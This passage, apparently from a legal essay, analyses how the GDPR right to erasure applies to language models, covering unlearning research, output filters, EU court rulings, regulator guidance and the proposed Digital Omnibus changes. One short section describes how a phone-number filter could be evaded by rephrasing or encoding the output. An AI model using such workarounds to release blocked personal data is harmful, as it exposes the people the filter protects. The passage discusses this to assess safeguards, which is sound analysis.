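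With photographs, it isn't even clear what the list should contain. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's images should cover family photos, or pictures in which the person is only in the background. Article 17 applies to the person's data in a group photo as much as in a portrait, but deleting the photo also removes everyone else in it. The company could instead crop out or blur the person, if its software can recognise them reliably.

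Even a complete and correct deletion can affect other people. Borkar and colleagues found that removing some people's details from training data can cause a model to memorise other people's. After retraining without Susan's number, the company would need to check whether the new model has started to reveal someone else's.

### Looking for the person in the model

The company could instead start with the model and test what it associates with Susan. Staufer tested 15 models this way on 200 people listed in the public database Wikidata. The test compares the probability a model gives to a true statement, such as a person's occupation, with the probabilities it gives to 100 false alternatives. It then corrects for what the model would predict about anybody, and about people with similar-looking names, so that a good guess based on a foreign-sounding name doesn't count as evidence that the model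 has learned about that person.

The results depended on how strictly Staufer counted correct answers. Llama 3.1-8B ranked the true answer first in 38.8% of cases for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known ones, averaged over 11 wordings of each statement. When one successful wording was enough, the figure for the well-known group rose above 80%. Counting any successful wording is better for an erasure request, because someone looking for Susan's number can also rephrase the question.

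The test could help the company decide what to delete, but someone has to supply the true answer first. It covered only occupation, language, birthplace, sex and citizenship, which are much easier to predict than a phone number. It measures the model's output but doesn't show which parameters are responsible.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, addressed that problem by choosing in advance where the data would be stored. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible parameters. They could then score unlearning methods on whether they changed the right parameters, with 0.5 being no better than chance. For email addresses in a one-billion-parameter model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515. A simple method that was given the location scored 0.915, as one would expect, and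 fewer of the deleted addresses came back after further training.

This is good evidence that current methods don't find where information is stored, even when they stop the model from giving it out. It is less clear whether a company needs to find it. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, the best existing method resisted recovery as well as the one that was given the location. The experiment also made the task easier than it would be in practice, since ordinary training may spread a person's details across the whole model. Even so, each group of 200 people shared tens of millions of parameters, so knowing the exact location would not have isolated Susan's data. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data should confine what the model memorises to chosen parameters from the start.

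### When the model can still infer the information

The sceptics' last argument is that a model can still infer personal information about someone whose data has been perfectly removed. Bogen and colleagues describe a company that deletes a person's records and then retrains its model from scratch. The new model has still learned from the records of similar people, so when a user enters facts about the person, such as an address and demographic details, it correctly infers something about the person's health.

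Bogen and colleagues say the model has arguably not meaningfully unlearned the information. That is true if the goal is to keep the person's health private. But Article 17 covers only the person's own data, which the company has erased. Deleting the records of everyone similar would remove data about people who never asked for erasure, and would make the model less useful for them. The EDPB's draft guidelines also support limiting erasure to the person's own data. Under them, the question is whether an inference depends on that data, and here the model makes the inference without it.

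The inference is better understood as a separate privacy harm. Like a correct guess at Susan's number, the chatbot's answer is itself personal data. The person it describes may have grounds to object to it or have it erased, and the user who asked for it may have legal duties too. None of this requires the company to retrain the model again.

One person's data can't always be separated from other people's, because other people's records may also contain it. A company that deletes a person's own records has not finished erasing their diagnosis if a sister's blog post in the training set also mentions it.

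## Whether blocking outputs counts as erasure, and what regulators have required

The company may prefer to leave the model's parameters alone and filter Susan's number out of the chatbot's answers. A filter is cheap and quick to install, and it works on a model that is already trained. The argument that filtering satisfies Article 17 draws mainly on two rulings about search engines.

### The search engine rulings

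In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed notices of an auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still returned links to the notices. In *Google Spain* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper published the page lawfully and keeps it online.

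That ruling applied the law that preceded the GDPR. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the court also considered Article 17. It held that EU law requires Google to remove links from the versions of its search engine for EU countries, but not from every version worldwide. Google must also prevent people in the EU from reaching the links through a name search, or at least seriously discourage them.

These rulings give companies a good argument that blocking outputs counts as erasure. Google didn't have to delete the pages from its own index, and people could still find them by searching for other words. So the CJEU accepted a limit on output as enough, and a filter that blocks Susan's number in response to any question would go further. *Google Spain* also requires a search engine to act within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Bogen and colleagues expect the law to judge AI developers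 similarly, by whether they made a reasonable effort.

The analogy is close when a chatbot looks up web pages before answering, because it is then working as a search engine. It is weaker for data in the model's parameters. The CJEU was dealing with links to a page that another organisation had lawfully published and that readers might have good reason to find, whereas people can find the sports club's page without Susan's number being in the parameters. Removing the links resolved Costeja González's complaint against Google, which was about what appeared when people searched for his name, but Susan wants the company to stop holding her number.

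Google also keeps its index on its own servers. If the chatbot company lets people download its model, they can run it without the filter, so blocking the number in the chatbot wouldn't protect Susan from them.

### How well filters work

A phone number is one of the easier things to block, because a filter can strip the spaces, hyphens and brackets from each answer and look for the ten digits. The filter would still miss the number if a user asked the chatbot to write it in words or in a simple code, unless the engineers had planned for that.

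Suppose the model produces Susan's number in one answer out of 100, and the filter misses 1% of those answers. The chance of a leak is then one in 10,000 per question, but the chance of at least one leak over 1,000 independent questions is 9.5%. Someone who finds a wording that gets past the filter can use it again, so the real risk could be higher.

Other information is harder to block without blocking too much. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy campaign group, complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date but could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, which would also block everything else about them. Later that year, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off before writing the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged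 the name by mistake. A filter on a name affects everyone who shares it, and many people are called David Mayer.

A weaker objection is that the company must keep Susan's number to block it. Article 17(3) lets a controller keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation, so if the law requires the company to block the number, keeping it on a short, well-protected list is probably acceptable.

### Whether the GDPR treats blocking as erasure

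Article 18 of the GDPR gives people a right to restrict processing, which is separate from the right to erasure. Restriction generally allows the company to store the data but do little else with them. Recital 67, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lists making data "unavailable to users" as one way to restrict processing, and that phrase fairly describes an output filter. If the processing was unlawful, Article 18 lets the person choose restriction instead of erasure, but it doesn't give the company that choice.

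However, the GDPR doesn't define erasure, and it need not mean physical destruction. Austria's data protection authority decided in 2018 that a company could comply by anonymizing the data, provided nobody could restore the link to the person without disproportionate effort. For a model, this could mean changing the parameters until nobody could realistically extract Susan's number, even if her sentence still had some influence on the model. This would in effect apply the EDPB's test for an anonymous model to one person.

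A separate filter fails that test because the company can switch it off and anyone who obtains the parameters can ignore it. Approximate unlearning could pass in principle, but the company would have to show that the number doesn't come back after further training or compression, and many current methods fail to prevent that.

### Whether cost can excuse a refusal

The GDPR mentions cost and effort in several places. Article 19 requires a controller that erases data to tell everyone it has passed the data to, unless this "proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". Article 25, on designing systems to protect data, takes the cost of implementation into account. Article 17(1) makes no such allowance, so the omission looks deliberate.

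In May 2024, a task force of EU data protection authorities set up to coordinate investigations of ChatGPT said that technical impossibility can't justify a failure to comply with the GDPR, especially since the law requires companies to plan for compliance when they design a system. By the same reasoning, a company that could have recorded its training run but chose not to is partly responsible for how expensive deletion has become.

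The CNIL is more lenient. In guidance from February 2025, it said that cost, impossibility or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns a model. It expects developers to retrain the model unless that would be disproportionate, in which case it accepts other measures such as output filters. Developers may handle several requests in one retraining. For filters, the CNIL prefers those that detect personal data in general to a blacklist of people who have complained.

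The best support for the CNIL's position is proportionality, a general principle of EU law. Recital 4 of the GDPR says that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other rights. But Article 17(3) already lists the exceptions to erasure, and a general principle is a weak basis for adding another.

Section 35 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act explicitly lets a controller restrict data instead of erasing them if erasure would take disproportionate effort and the person has little interest in erasure. This exception applies only to non-automated processing, such as paper files, so a language model would not qualify.

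### What an authority can order

Cost matters more clearly when a supervisory authority decides how to deal with a breach. In its 2024 Opinion, the EDPB says that an authority may consider a measure's technical and financial feasibility, along with the risks to people, the seriousness of the breach and the amount of personal data involved. If a company trained its model unlawfully, the authority could fine it, temporarily limit the processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the authority could order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that this is proportionate. It may also consider whether the company could remedy the breach by retraining the model.

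An authority can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it. But the CJEU ruled in *TR v Land Hessen* (2024), which the EDPB cites, that an authority doesn't have to take corrective action every time it finds a breach. A person who complains to an authority therefore can't insist on retraining.

The Opinion says that unlawful training may make a model's later use unlawful if the model still contains personal data. Another company that deploys the model should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The developer may have to notify that company of an erasure under Article 19. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier breach shouldn't make that operation unlawful. This gives developers a reason to remove personal data, but it also lets them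 keep models they built unlawfully.

The EDPB also suggests measures that a developer can take to protect people:

- waiting for a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can exercise their rights
- offering an unconditional opt-out before the processing starts
- accepting erasure requests even when none of the grounds in Article 17(1) applies
- letting people report memorised data and explain how to reproduce them, so that the developer can test unlearning methods
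- filtering outputs, or training the model further to remove or suppress personal data

This list is meant to help a developer that relies on legitimate interests, the GDPR's legal basis for processing that serves a real need and doesn't unduly harm the people concerned. The EDPB warns against confusing these measures with what the GDPR already requires. A filter may therefore help the company argue that its processing is lawful, but being on the list doesn't make it a substitute for erasure when Susan has a valid ground.

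### Complaints and enforcement

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. As one condition for lifting the block, it told OpenAI to let people correct false information about themselves or, if correction was technically impossible, have it erased. OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure and said it could not yet correct the errors. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April.

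In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a proper legal basis. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. Because it did not order OpenAI to delete or retrain a model, the case was a poor precedent for removing personal data from model parameters even before a court in Rome annulled the fine.

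In March 2025 noyb asked more directly for changes to a model, in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, although the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model so that it would stop producing such errors. By then ChatGPT was searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information could still be in the model. The case is now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI in the EU.

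Removal might not help Holmen much. The murder story was probably never in the training data, so there may be nothing to delete, and a model retrained without any mention of him could still generate a false claim that he committed a crime. His complaint relies mainly on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Reliable suppression is a better remedy than removal for an invented accusation. Susan's case is different because her number is accurate and came from a sentence that the company can identify.

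Ireland's Data Protection Commission has concentrated on what companies do before training. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025, under which companies voluntarily discuss their plans before launch. The document has a section on the right to object but none on erasure.

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages collected through AI agents that users connect to their email and messaging accounts. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) says that such training breaches the GDPR, and that some companies have also promised not to train on sensitive data such as health information. It says people can opt out of training, but doesn't mention erasure. Keeping messages out of the training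 data protects people much better than trying to remove them later, but it doesn't help Susan, whose number the company has already used.

### Deleting the whole model

The strongest remedy so far comes from the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In one case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. A settlement finalised in May 2021 required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed using users' photos.

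Deleting a whole model avoids having to find one person's data in its parameters. Deletion was easier to justify for Everalbum, which had allegedly deceived many users to obtain its data, than it would be for a general-purpose chatbot that had retained one person's phone number. The FTC was also enforcing a ban on deceptive business practices, so its order doesn't settle what an individual can demand under Article 17.

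### Sensitive data in the proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and published it as document ST 14756/26, but neither the proposal nor the Council's position is law.

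The European Commission proposed a new exception to the GDPR's ban on processing special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. It would cover such data when they end up in an AI system or its training data by accident. The developer would have to try to keep the data out and remove any that it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead protect the data from being disclosed or used to produce outputs.

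The Council tightened this rule during the negotiations. Its June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2026), required erasure "without undue delay" and raised the threshold to "manifestly" disproportionate effort, such as having to re-engineer the model. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the rule survived in some form in October.

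| Text | What the developer must do | When it may protect the data instead |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Remove the data | Removal takes disproportionate effort |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Erase the data without undue delay | Erasure is technically impossible or takes manifestly disproportionate effort |
| Council position, October 2026, as Cornelißen describes it | Delete the data | Deletion is technically impossible |

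Cornelißen does not mention disproportionate effort in describing the October text. Whether the final law allows for it could decide many cases, because retraining a large model is usually possible but very expensive. A developer might have to retrain if the law allowed only for technical impossibility, but a filter would often be enough if it also allowed for disproportionate effort.

The June draft of the proposal said that personal data may in some instances "be retained in the AI system or the AI model", which is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg DPA's view that a language model never contains any. The proposal also explicitly allows for the effort required of developers, which implies that current law does not.

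Susan's phone number isn't sensitive data in this legal sense, so the new exception wouldn't cover it. Oddly, a developer could rely on technical difficulty if its model contained someone's diagnosis, but would have no matching rule for a phone number. A court might extend the same allowance to ordinary data, although the text doesn't provide for that.

### Article 88bis and legitimate interests

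Under the Council's other main proposal on AI, Article 88bis, companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use for training is contested. According to Cornelißen, a company would still have to weigh its interest against the interests of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply whatever legal basis the company used.

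Member states opposed the article's forerunner, Article 88c, in an April draft, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. In June, Denmark complained that little real simplification was left for AI without it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026). The provision returned in October under its new number.

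Supporters say the package will help European businesses. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, said it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", in a statement quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A clear legal basis would also spare developers from defending the same basic argument before each national authority.

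The campaign group noyb sees Article 88bis as a gift to the largest technology companies. In *AI* (2026), it argues that the article would make AI processing lawful almost automatically, even for people who have never used an AI company's products and for data they posted decades ago. It adds that the article's safeguards only repeat existing duties.

The last point is fair. The Commission's version would have given people an unconditional right to object, according to dig.watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, whereas Article 21 lets a company refuse if it shows compelling legitimate grounds. But if the balancing test remains, as Cornelißen says, noyb goes too far in calling the processing automatically lawful. Germany also voted against the Council's position, with Austria and Estonia, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, although noyb says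 Germany supported it. Germany's reported objections, however, were about cookies and trade secrets.

Article 88bis would make it harder for Susan to argue that the company had no lawful basis for training on her number. She could still object and ask for erasure on the basis of her objection. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object largely theoretical once data are in a trained model. That is a reasonable worry about the model already in use, but a successful objection would still affect the dataset and future models.

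The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the current Article 17, which does not address cost, continues to apply.
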